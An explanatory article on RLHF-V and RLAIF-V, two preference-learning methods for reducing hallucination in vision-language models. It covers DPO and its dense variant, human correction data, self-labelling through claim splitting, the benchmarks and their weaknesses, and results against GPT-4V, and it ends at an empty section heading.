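# RLHF-V and RLAIF-V: training vision-language models to hallucinate less

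## Hallucination about images and learning from preference pairs

RLHF-V and RLAIF-V are two methods for training vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Both aim to stop these models from describing things that are not in the picture. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on answers that people had corrected, while *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used labels from openly available models instead. The papers came out in December 2023 and May 2024 and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2024 and 2025. Tianyu Yu and Yuan Yao, of Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, worked on both papers, and researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology, Alibaba and Peng Cheng Laboratory joined them for *RLAIF-V*. The researchers tried their methods on OmniLMM and MiniCPM-V, vision-language models published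 by the open-source organisation OpenBMB.

### How the models learn, and what goes wrong

A vision-language model of this period joins two existing networks, an image encoder and a language model. The image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. The language model takes in those vectors along with the prompt and produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In LLaVA, an open model that much of this research builds on, a single linear layer maps the image vectors into the language model's word embedding space.

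Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to associate words with visual content from very large sets of images paired with text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to questions and requests, so that it can converse about an image as well as caption it.

In this field, hallucination means text in an answer that the image does not support: an absent object, a wrong number, a wrong colour or position. Yu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a small black dog on a wooden floor, watching a television that shows another dog. The model InstructBLIP first described the scene correctly, then added three more dogs to the room. LLaVA-RLHF added two remote controls, a bowl and two people, "possibly watching the television along with the dog". It used "possibly" only for what the people were doing and stated their presence as fact.

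These inventions are plausible, which makes them hard for a user to catch. Several models report a person in any picture of a street. To measure the effect, the RLHF-V team took the ten objects most common in living rooms, such as books, couches and remote controls, and counted how often models reported them wrongly. For LLaVA-1.5, the rate was 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% over pictures of living rooms. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that models mention absent objects mostly in the middle and later parts of a description, perhaps because one mistake leads to the next.

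### Where the errors come from

RLHF-V attributes hallucination mainly to instruction tuning, which gives the model answers to imitate but never marks any as wrong. As a result, the model never learns to tell a reasonable inference about a scene from an invention.

They also blame the training data. Pretraining text comes from the web, and much of it mentions things the accompanying image does not show, so training models on it is "essentially teaching them to hallucinate". ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote most of the instruction data from text annotations, without access to the images. For LLaVA, a text-only GPT-4 produced about 150,000 dialogues from captions and object coordinates. Even correct text can become false during training, because random cropping, a common way to add variety, may remove an object the text mentions.

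Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* that whoever writes the example answers does not know how much of the image the model can make out. If an answer names a detail too small for the image encoder to resolve, imitating that answer trains the model to guess.

There is some direct evidence that bad training text contributes to hallucination. RLHF-V reports the results of fine-tuning Muffin, its starting model, on cleaner data from VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with answers from human annotators. In a human check of 146 answers, the share containing a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 65.1%. The rate for wrong numbers fell from 26.0% to 17.1%, but the rate for invented objects, the fault that gets the most attention, did not improve (33.6% before, 34.3% after).

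### From ranked answers to DPO

Preference learning supplies the missing negative signal through preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the established way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers sampled from an instruction-tuned model. A separate reward model then learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This requires training several large models and sampling new answers throughout, and it is often unstable.

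Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal, high reward with a penalty for drift, and use the fact that the ideal solution has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down exponentially with the reward. Turning that relation around expresses the reward in terms of the model itself:

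$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input (image and prompt) and $y$ an answer. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, also known as the policy, gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalises drift from the reference. $Z(x)$ is a normalising sum over every possible answer. Nobody can compute it in practice, but it depends only on the input, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. What remains of the reward is $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio, and the loss needs nothing else:

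$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the better answer in a pair, and $\rho_l is the same ratio for the worse one. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss for that pair drops to about 0.41 with $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in RLHF-V.

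Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### Why ranking whole answers works poorly

DPO can use preference pairs from any source. Usually, a person reads two complete answers and picks one. RLHF-V argues that this method has two problems when the answers are long image descriptions.

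Annotators find long answers hard to compare because the answers tend to be wrong in different places. One may misread a clock and get everything else right, while the other gets the time right but invents an object. Neither is clearly better, and annotators often disagree. Even when they agree, the label does not give the correct answer. If both descriptions misread the clock, the right time does not appear anywhere in the data.

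The other problem is that the model can learn little from each label. Yu and colleagues split the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into the part that matters (here, accuracy about the image), superficial regularities that happen to go with preferred answers, such as certain words, and random variation in phrasing. A ranking covers all of these at once. DPO computes the log-probability of an answer as a sum over its tokens and treats them all alike, so it doesn't single out the one false word in a long description. The random variation averages out only over many pairs, and the superficial regularities don't average out at all, so a model may learn those instead of accuracy.

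Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for about 3,000 dollars and told the annotators to put freedom from hallucination first. Ordinary RLHF on that data, with the larger of two reward models they tried, raised the model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, from 86.3 to 93.4. Its score on their hallucination test stayed at 1.8. They attributed this to the model earning reward with longer answers rather than truer ones. When they gave the reward model captions of the image to check against, the hallucination score improved to 2.1. Rankings are cheap, at about 30 cents each, but much of what a model learns from them can be unrelated to hallucination. To address this, RLHF-V had people rewrite the false passages, and RLAIF-V had a model check an answer's claims one at a time.

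### The tests, and what each can miss

Four tests recur in the evidence on both methods.

**Object HalBench** measures how often a model invents objects when describing images in detail. Its two rates are based on CHAIR, a metric from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The RLHF-V version uses 300 images from COCO, whose objects annotators have labelled, and eight wordings of the request for a description. ChatGPT lists the objects mentioned in each answer, which are then checked against COCO's labels to find those absent from the image. The response-level rate is the share of answers that mention at least one absent object, excluding answers that mention no COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that refer to absent objects.

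CHAIR checks only for COCO's 80 object types, so it misses other invented objects and any wrong colours or positions. *THRONE* (2024), which proposes a rival benchmark, points out that CHAIR also ignores how much of the image a caption covers, so short, incomplete captions can score well. Using a similar measure on other images, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4V hallucinated in more of its descriptions than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%) but also mentioned more of the objects in the images (67.1% against 49.4%).

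The RLHF-V team built **MHumanEval** from 50 Object HalBench items and all 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. Human annotators mark every false passage, whatever its type, which makes it the broadest of the four and the closest to what users care about. But it has only 146 items, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and gaps of a few points between models mean little. It also reports a response-level rate, so an answer with one error counts the same as an answer with ten.

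**MMHal-Bench**, by Sun and colleagues, has 96 questions in eight categories, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about things that are not in the image. The team chose questions that one version of LLaVA got wrong. A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image. Sun and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether answers from two models contained hallucinations. RLHF-V found GPT-4's grading unreliable because the reference texts leave out much of what is in the images, so it used human judges instead. RLAIF-V went back to GPT-4 and reported that people agreed with its verdict on 85 of 100 pairs of answers. The two papers' hallucination rates on this test are therefore not comparable. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score high.

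**AMBER** has 1,004 images with labels for 337 object types. One part asks for descriptions and measures coverage as well as hallucination, which would partly fix the problem with Object HalBench. The RLAIF-V paper uses only the other part: 14,216 yes/no questions about whether objects exist, what they are like and whether they touch. These are easy to mark, but a model can score well or badly by favouring "yes" or "no". *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the questions so that the correct answers flipped. The accuracy of one version of Qwen-VL fell from 76.1% to 44.0%, and across 20 model versions the correlation between scores on the original and rewritten questions was only 0.36. Yes/no accuracy is also weak evidence about long answers, which is why the RLHF-V paper had left such tests out.

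Both papers measure themselves against GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023 and the strongest commercial system in their comparisons.

| Test | Who or what judges | GPT-4V's result |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | Comparison with COCO labels | 13.6% of answers, 7.3% of object mentions |
| MHumanEval | People | 45.9% of answers |
| MMHal-Bench | People (RLHF-V paper) | 31.3% of answers |
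| MMHal-Bench | GPT-4 (RLAIF-V paper) | 28.1% of answers |
| AMBER, yes/no part | Comparison with the answer key | 83.4% accuracy |

The gap between 13.6% and 45.9% for the same model shows how much a count of common objects misses. Beating GPT-4V's scores was notable in 2024 but would not be now, because newer models have long since overtaken it. Newer models still hallucinate, however. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much more recent systems on 2,170 questions of their own and found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and 5.1. Among open models, Qwen3-VL-8B had a hallucination rate of 32.7%, compared with 29.8% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the newer model is better at reasoning.

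## RLHF-V: training on human corrections

RLHF-V still trains on preference pairs, but an annotator creates each pair by taking a single answer from the model and rewriting only the passages that are wrong. The original becomes the worse answer in the pair and the edited version the better one.

### The correction data

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a clock tower. The model described a clock face on each side of the tower, a time of 11:50, and orange and pink flags. The edited version has the clock face on the front, a time of 15:26, and red, green, yellow and blue flags. A second description of the same photograph gave the time as 11:20, so ranking it against the first would not have supplied the right time.

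The data set has about 1,400 prompts. Some come from existing instruction data, and others are image-description requests written by GPT-4. Muffin, the starting model, answered all of them. The edited answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments each, for about 3,700 corrections in total. Of these, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other things. Object HalBench cannot detect the non-object errors, which account for nearly three in five corrections.

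A larger set of about 5,700 items followed in January 2024. It adds images such as artworks and landmarks, and corrected answers from other models, according to the project's code repository, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*. The licence allows only non-commercial use. The results below come from the original 1,400 items.

The case for editing rests on the three-part split of the difference between two answers, which the researchers write as

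$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

where $Y_p$ is the true preference (accuracy), $Y_s$ the superficial regularities and $Y_n$ the random variation in phrasing. Between two separately written answers, $Y_n$ is large. Editing keeps almost all the wording fixed, so it nearly vanishes.

Yu and colleagues say that editing also removes $Y_s$. This is less certain, because annotators have habits. If they often delete an invented object without replacing it, corrected answers will tend to name fewer things. A model could learn to name fewer things without getting any better at reading the image.

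### Giving corrected words more weight

Dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), RLHF-V's version of DPO, gives the corrected tokens extra weight when it adds up the log-probabilities, and divides by the total weight:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right]$$

$$N=|y_u|+\gamma\,|y_c|$$

Here $y_i$ is a token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it in the answer. The set $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens, and $y_c$ contains the changed ones, which are the annotator's corrections in the corrected answer and the wrong tokens they replaced in the original. The constant $\gamma$ is 5, and $\beta$ is 0.5 as before. Dividing by $N$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so an answer cannot gain a higher score just by being longer. This score replaces the log-probability in the DPO loss, for both the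 model in training and the reference model.

Suppose, for example, that both answers in a pair have 20 tokens and the annotator changed 2 of them. With equal weights, those two tokens make up 10% of the score. With $\gamma$ at 5, $N$ is 18 + 5 × 2 = 28, and their share rises to 10/28, or about 36%.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of each correct token in the better answer by 0.7, lowers that of each wrong token in the worse answer by 0.7, and changes nothing else. The better answer's score rises by 5 × 1.4 / 28 = 0.25, and the worse answer's score falls by the same amount. Multiplying the resulting gap of 0.5 by $\beta$ gives 0.25, so the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.576. With $\gamma$ at 1, the loss would fall only to 0.659.

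Setting $\gamma$ to 1 does not exactly reproduce plain DPO, which sums over tokens without dividing. On the same example, plain DPO's loss would drop to about 0.22. When pairs are made by editing, plain DPO already directs most of the training at the corrected passages, and $\gamma$ strengthens that emphasis. The two answers are identical up to the first correction, so their log-probabilities cancel in the subtraction. After it, most of the words still match but follow a different context, so their log-probabilities cancel only partly.

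### The rest of the recipe

Two other changes address faulty training data. Before using any corrections, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, and they left out random cropping.

Muffin joins the image encoder BEiT-3 to Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters. The team trained all the parameters and went through the corrections seven times. Training took less than an hour on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre chips.

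### Results against the starting model

On Object HalBench, 50.5% of Muffin's descriptions included an invented object, compared with 12.2% of RLHF-V's and 13.6% of GPT-4V's. The share of object mentions that were wrong fell from 24.5% for Muffin to 7.5% for RLHF-V. Human annotators found smaller relative gains, with the share of answers containing any error falling from 74.7% to 55.5% on MHumanEval and from 68.8% to 52.1% on MMHal-Bench. GPT-4V did much better than RLHF-V on both of these human-evaluated benchmarks.

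The paper's abstract reports a 34.8% reduction in the hallucination rate. That figure covers only object errors on MHumanEval, where the share of answers containing them fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. Across all error types, the rate fell by about 26%, and more than half of RLHF-V's answers still contained an error.

The team also trained versions of the model, each with one part of the training changed. The table gives the share of MHumanEval's 146 answers with each kind of error.

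| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V (corrections with DDPO) | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| RLHF-V with cropping | 18.5% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

Half of the overall gain came from tuning on VQAv2, before the model was trained on any corrections. VQAv2 tuning accounts for most of the drop in number errors, while all of the improvement on objects and positions came in the correction stage.

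VQAv2 tuning and the corrections also seem to have helped with different kinds of answer. MHumanEval combines 96 questions from MMHal-Bench with 50 image descriptions. If the annotators' verdicts on the shared questions are the same in both tests, subtracting them gives the results for the descriptions alone. On the questions, VQAv2 tuning cut the number of faulty answers from 66 to 56, and the corrections then cut it to 50. On the descriptions, the corrections made the larger difference. VQAv2 tuning cut the number of faulty descriptions from 43 to 39, and the corrections then cut it to 31. Fifty descriptions is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because VQAv2 contains only short answers.

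The evidence for DDPO itself is weak. It beat plain DPO by about three answers out of 146. The two tied on objects, DDPO did better on positions, and plain DPO did better on numbers. Differences this small could easily be chance. The result is equally consistent with the edited pairs producing nearly all the improvement, though Yu and colleagues present it as showing the advantage of DDPO.

The argument against cropping has a similar problem. Restoring cropping raised the overall error rate by the equivalent of about six answers, but it also gave the lowest rate of object errors in the table, even though missing objects were the main reason to avoid it. The drop in VQAv2 accuracy is a firmer argument for leaving cropping out. On that test of about 107,000 questions, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.1% with cropping.

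### Corrections compared with rankings

To compare corrections with rankings directly, Yu and colleagues replaced their correction data with 2,200 human rankings about hallucination from Sun and colleagues' LLaVA-RLHF. They trained on increasing amounts of each kind and measured the results on MHumanEval. With 200 corrected answers, the hallucination rate was about as low as with roughly ten times as many rankings. Both the hallucination rate and the number of errors kept falling as the number of corrected answers increased to the full 1,400.

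This is the best evidence for the method's central idea, though the gap may be narrower than eleven to one. At the average rate, 200 corrected answers contain about 530 separate corrections, and rewriting a passage takes an annotator more work than choosing between two answers. The corrections also apply to Muffin's own mistakes, while the rankings compare answers by a LLaVA model, whose mistakes Muffin may not share. Some of the advantage could come from training Muffin on its own mistakes rather than from the editing itself.

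RLHF-V's data and method had a weaker effect on LLaVA than on Muffin. They lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate by 5.9% in relative terms and its number of errors by 13.8%. The corrections lowered the hallucination rate of Muffin tuned on VQAv2 by about 15%.

Later researchers' main objection to learning from corrections is that corrected answers often don't match what the model would produce itself. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, call data "on-policy" if the reference model would have a reasonable chance of producing it. Corrected answers are often not on-policy, because they contain words that the model would hardly ever have chosen. DPO's ideal solution scales the reference model's probabilities up or down, so an answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training.

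When the better answer starts with a very low probability, DPO reduces the weight on the pair too soon. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct time on the clock tower from one in a million to one in a thousand. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the probability of the worse answer doesn't change, the pair's weight in further updates drops from 0.5 to about 0.03, even though the model would still almost never give the right time.

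*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) makes the related argument that a model's habitual hallucinations keep most of their probability after it is trained on answers written by others.

RLHF-V's results rule out the strongest version of this objection. Plain DPO on the corrections cut object errors by about a third, so the model learned something from them. Most of each corrected answer is still Muffin's own text, which limits the mismatch. DDPO's division by $N$ also helps. In the 20-token example above, it would leave the pair with a weight of about 0.35 after the same thousandfold increase.

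The milder claim that models learn less from corrections than they could remains plausible. To address this, Yang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the corrected answers to make them likely, then apply DPO. Their method keeps RLHF-V's heavier weighting of the corrected parts but gets the corrections from GPT-4V.

### Objects that the scene suggests

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V had stopped inferring objects from the type of scene, by repeating their living-room count for kitchens, bathrooms and streets. The table shows averages across the four scenes, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

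| Model | All images | Matching scene | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.8% | 31.0% | 9.2 | 42% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 18.3% | 23.5% | 5.2 | 28% |
| Qwen-VL | 21.3% | 26.2% | 5.0 | 23% |
| RLHF-V | 3.9% | 5.6% | 1.7 | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 5.7% | 10.8% | 5.0 | 88% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that corrections teach a model where reasonable generalisation ends, because the rise in percentage points is smallest for RLHF-V. But a model that rarely invents these objects in any scene will tend to show a small rise. In relative terms, the scene affected RLHF-V as much as LLaVA-1.5. RLHF-V invents far fewer of these objects, which is what matters to a user, but the test does not show that it relies less on the scene when it does invent one.

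RLHF-V's lead over GPT-4V also varies by scene. It comes from living rooms and bathrooms. In living rooms, GPT-4V's rate rose by 11.2 points and RLHF-V's by 2.5. In kitchens and streets, GPT-4V's rate rose less than RLHF-V's.

### Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per answer as RLHF-V, which they attribute mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model. RLHF-V's narrow lead on Object HalBench therefore looks less impressive, because GPT-4V described far more of the image and was about as accurate per object mentioned (7.3% wrong, against 7.5% for RLHF-V).

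The more important comparison is with Muffin, the base model. The paper reports no object counts for that comparison, but it does report helpfulness scores, which Yu and colleagues describe as comparable to Muffin's. On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0. On LLaVA-Bench, the score for conversation rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6. Each LLaVA-Bench score is based on only 30 questions, so none of these changes is conclusive. Still, the drop in detailed description is what we would expect if the model were giving less detail.

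Shorter answers alone do not explain the improvement. LRV, an earlier model whose developers limited the length of its answers, scored 47.3 for detailed description, yet people still found errors in 82.9% of its MHumanEval answers, the highest rate in the comparison.

Yu and colleagues also tried to get more detailed answers from their model by fine-tuning it on 1,200 long image descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then named 1.8 times as many objects, but its MHumanEval rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's. The share of answers with object errors rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. They attribute this to details in GPT-4V's descriptions that the smaller model cannot make out, which matches Sun and colleagues' warning about example answers.

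Some of that increase comes from naming more objects, because each one is another chance to be wrong. If each mention had kept the same chance of error, independently of the others, naming 1.8 times as many objects would have raised the rate of object errors from 21.9% to about 36%. The rest of the rise, to 45.2%, suggests that the model also became less accurate per object, as the explanation predicts. Some of RLHF-V's low rate could likewise come from naming few objects.

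*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) later measured this effect directly in four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other teams had trained with preference methods, including RLAIF-V but not RLHF-V. All four hallucinated less than the original model, but they also mentioned fewer of the objects in the image, between 65.1% and 76.2% compared with 80.5% for the original.

Lee then made the original model end its answers earlier, by raising the score of the token that ends an answer, until it mentioned as few of the real objects as each trained version. For three of the four trained versions, this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the drop in the mention-level rate on COCO images. It reproduced about 60% of the drop for RLAIF-V, which therefore kept a real advantage. The fourth version, HA-DPO, had no measurable advantage left.

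The trained models still wrote 75 to 93 words per description, against 90 for the original, but named fewer kinds of object, so answer length would not have revealed the drop in coverage. When Lee made three of them write more, 94% to 96% of the added object mentions repeated something they had already named. *CHiP* (2025), which describes another preference method, also reports similar length and lower coverage. In a manual check, its model tended to leave out objects that were ambiguous or uncertain in the image.

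The corrections are partly meant to teach the model to leave out doubtful objects, which is often the right choice. But for people who cannot see the picture, such as the visually impaired users Yu and colleagues mention, a missing object may matter as much as an invented one.

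## RLAIF-V: training on labels from open models

Correcting answers by hand is slow, and each new model makes its own mistakes. The usual substitute for human annotators was GPT-4V. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used it to rate answers to 82,400 prompts, at about 0.4 cents per prompt. Yu and colleagues object that this copies a stronger model's abilities, so it helps only while a stronger model exists. They wanted labels from open models that were at most slightly stronger than the model being trained.

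RLAIF-V tests two arrangements. In the first, LLaVA 1.5 (7 billion parameters) learned from labels by LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion). In the second, OmniLMM (12 billion) labelled its own answers. The two models in the first arrangement are only loosely comparable, since LLaVA-NeXT invented objects in 12.6% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, against 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5, so only the second arrangement tests whether a model can improve without help from a better one.

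### From a prompt to a preference pair

The process starts with deconfounded sampling, in which the model being trained answers the same prompt several times with only the random seed changed. The candidates therefore share a style, so a preference between them should mostly reflect accuracy. RLHF-V's editing had the same purpose and controlled style more tightly, since two sampled descriptions still differ in phrasing throughout. But with sampling, the better answer is always written by the model itself, which avoids the objection that DPO learns poorly from unfamiliar text.

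A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that the labeller can check separately, and leaves out opinions. It also turns each claim into a yes/no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" RLAIF-V uses a small Llama 3 model for both jobs, trained on 2,000 examples from a larger one.

The labeller model receives the image and one question at a time. The method compares the probabilities it gives to answering "yes" and "no", and rejects the claim if "no" is more likely. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims:

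$$S(y)=-n_{\mathrm{rej}}$$

Any two answers to the same prompt can form a preference pair if their scores differ. The team randomly chose at most two pairs per prompt to reduce the amount of training.

Labelling an answer is easier than writing one, because the labeller only has to recognise a false statement when asked about it directly. Before this training, OmniLMM answered 86.5% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly, yet 52.7% of its MHumanEval answers contained an error. This difference helps explain how a model could usefully label its own answers.

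Self-labelling can't catch an error that the model also makes when questioned. Sampling has a related limit. Yang and colleagues point out that both answers in a pair may contain the same hallucination, and as with human rankings, such a pair can't correct it. They argue that the method therefore needs a lot of data and several rounds of training.

### Counting errors or taking their share

Suppose one description of a street makes ten claims, two of them wrong, and another makes three claims, one of them wrong. The first scores −2 and the second −1, so the second is preferred. If the score were the share of wrong claims, the first would be preferred, with 20% against 33%. The first description also contains eight true claims instead of two.

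Counting the wrong claims in an answer favours answers that say less, and an answer with no checkable claims gets the best possible score. Using the share of claims that are wrong favours longer answers instead, because a model could lower that share by adding obviously true claims.

Yu and colleagues tested both rules. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made by counting and 83.3% of those made by share. Training on the pairs made by counting also gave a lower hallucination rate on MHumanEval, 41.8% compared with 53.4% for share. Extreme cases like the street example are probably uncommon, since answers sampled from one model under the same settings tend to have similar lengths.

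These agreement figures are weaker evidence than they appear, partly because ties counted as agreement. An evaluator agreed with a pair if the preferred answer was at least as good as the other. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but both rates would fit a sample of 30, in which case counting won by four pairs. The first version of the paper, from May 2024, gave a "pairwise accuracy" of 70.0% for counting and 58.0% for share for the same two training runs, but didn't define the measure. In that version, Yu and colleagues also tried averaging the labeller's probabilities of "yes", which came close to counting on pairwise accuracy (69.0%) and did better on AMBER, but worse on MHumanEval.

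To keep the model from learning that shorter answers are generally better, the final method drops pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the two sides differ by less than one word on average. However, the filter only compares word counts, and an answer can keep its length while making fewer claims. Claim splitting ignores opinions, so remarks about mood can't be counted as errors. When asked for a thorough description of a crowded truck, the trained 7B model mentioned its "lively and vibrant vibe" and ended with the atmosphere of fun. This is only one example, but it is consistent with Lee's finding that the model's descriptions cover fewer objects at nearly the original length.

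### Four rounds of training

DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs. As the model changes, it stops making some of the mistakes in those pairs and may start making others. RLAIF-V therefore trains in rounds. In each round, the latest model answers 4,000 new prompts, the labeller scores the answers, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

Both models went through four rounds, using 16,000 prompts in all. The images included everyday photographs, film stills, landmarks and pictures containing text. In each round, DPO made four passes over the pairs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, collecting the labelled data took 48 hours for the 7B model and 50 hours for the 12B model, while training took 6 and 8 hours respectively.

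In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues compared training in rounds with ordinary, single-round DPO on the 12B model. Single-round training soon stopped helping, while the multi-round version kept reducing invented objects.

### Letting the trained model choose its answer

After training, the log probability ratio from DPO's loss can also serve as a reward for scoring new answers. RLAIF-V uses it for best-of-N sampling, where the model samples N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This stage uses no claim splitting or separate labeller.

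The raw reward is a sum over tokens, and it tends to favour short answers. If the log ratio averaged −0.02 per token, for instance, a 50-token answer would total −1 and an equally good 100-token answer −2. The team therefore divides by the number of tokens, $T$:

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

RLAIF-V tested the effect by using the 12B model's reward to choose among 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5. The chosen answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples without the division, and 3.9 words longer with it. The same reward also reduced invented objects when it was used to choose among answers from Qwen-VL-Chat, so one trained model can be used to score answers from others. This method requires generating and scoring N answers for every one that the user sees.

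### Results

The first three columns of the table show the share of answers that contain a hallucination. The last column shows accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions, to which best-of-N does not apply.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% | 73.5% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 10.5% | 44.5% | 32.3% | 76.8% |
| RLAIF-V 7B, best of 32 | 6.8% | 39.7% | 28.1% | – |
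| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4% | 52.7% | 36.5% | 86.5% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 4.5% | 35.6% | 32.3% | 88.0% |
| RLAIF-V 12B, best of 16 | 4.5% | 29.5% | 26.0% | – |
| GPT-4V | 13.6% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 83.4% |

Both models improved on every test. The 7B model outperformed its labeller, LLaVA-NeXT, which had errors in 53.4% of its MHumanEval answers. Scores on MMStar, a test of general ability, rose slightly for both models, from 33.3 to 35.4 and from 39.7 to 40.9.

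As with RLHF-V, the largest reductions were for common objects. The 7B model's rate of descriptions with invented objects fell by 81% in relative terms, but its rate of answers with any error fell by only 34%. For the 12B model, best-of-N did not change the response-level rate on Object HalBench, though it removed errors from about nine more of MHumanEval's 146 answers.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because they differ between versions of the paper. In the first version, Yu and colleagues reported MHumanEval rates of 37.7% and 29.5% for the two trained models without best-of-N, clearly better than the final 44.5% and 35.6%. OmniLMM's Object HalBench rate before training also changed, from 12.2% in the first version to 19.4% in the final one. A change in the training recipe can't explain that second difference, so the testing or the version of OmniLMM must have changed as well.

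### What claim splitting contributes

To test claim splitting, the team also had labellers score whole answers, using a long prompt with separate scales from 0 to 3 for accuracy and helpfulness. With LLaVA-NeXT as labeller, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% with claim splitting. Ties count as agreement, so 66.7% may be no better than chance. If a third of the pairs were ties, choosing at random would give the same result.

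The first version of the paper repeats the comparison with three labellers. The table shows LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench after training on labels from each. In that version, the rate before training was 53.6%.

| Labeller | Scores for whole answers | Claim splitting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B (itself) | 48.4% | 39.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | 46.7% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 58.4% | 20.6% |

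Splitting answers into claims worked better than scoring whole answers with every labeller, and the gap widened as the labeller grew. Whole-answer scores from the largest labeller made the model slightly worse, though the final paper gives 53.1% for that run, which is still almost no improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the whole-answer prompt also rewards helpfulness and uses a coarse scale, but the differences in results are large.

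The table also shows that LLaVA 1.5, a weak model, improved by labelling its own answers, but LLaVA-NeXT's labels removed more than twice as many of the faulty descriptions. Much of the 7B model's headline result therefore depends on having a stronger labeller. OmniLMM may have succeeded in labelling its own answers because it was already good at yes/no questions.

### Comparison with GPT-4V's labels and human corrections

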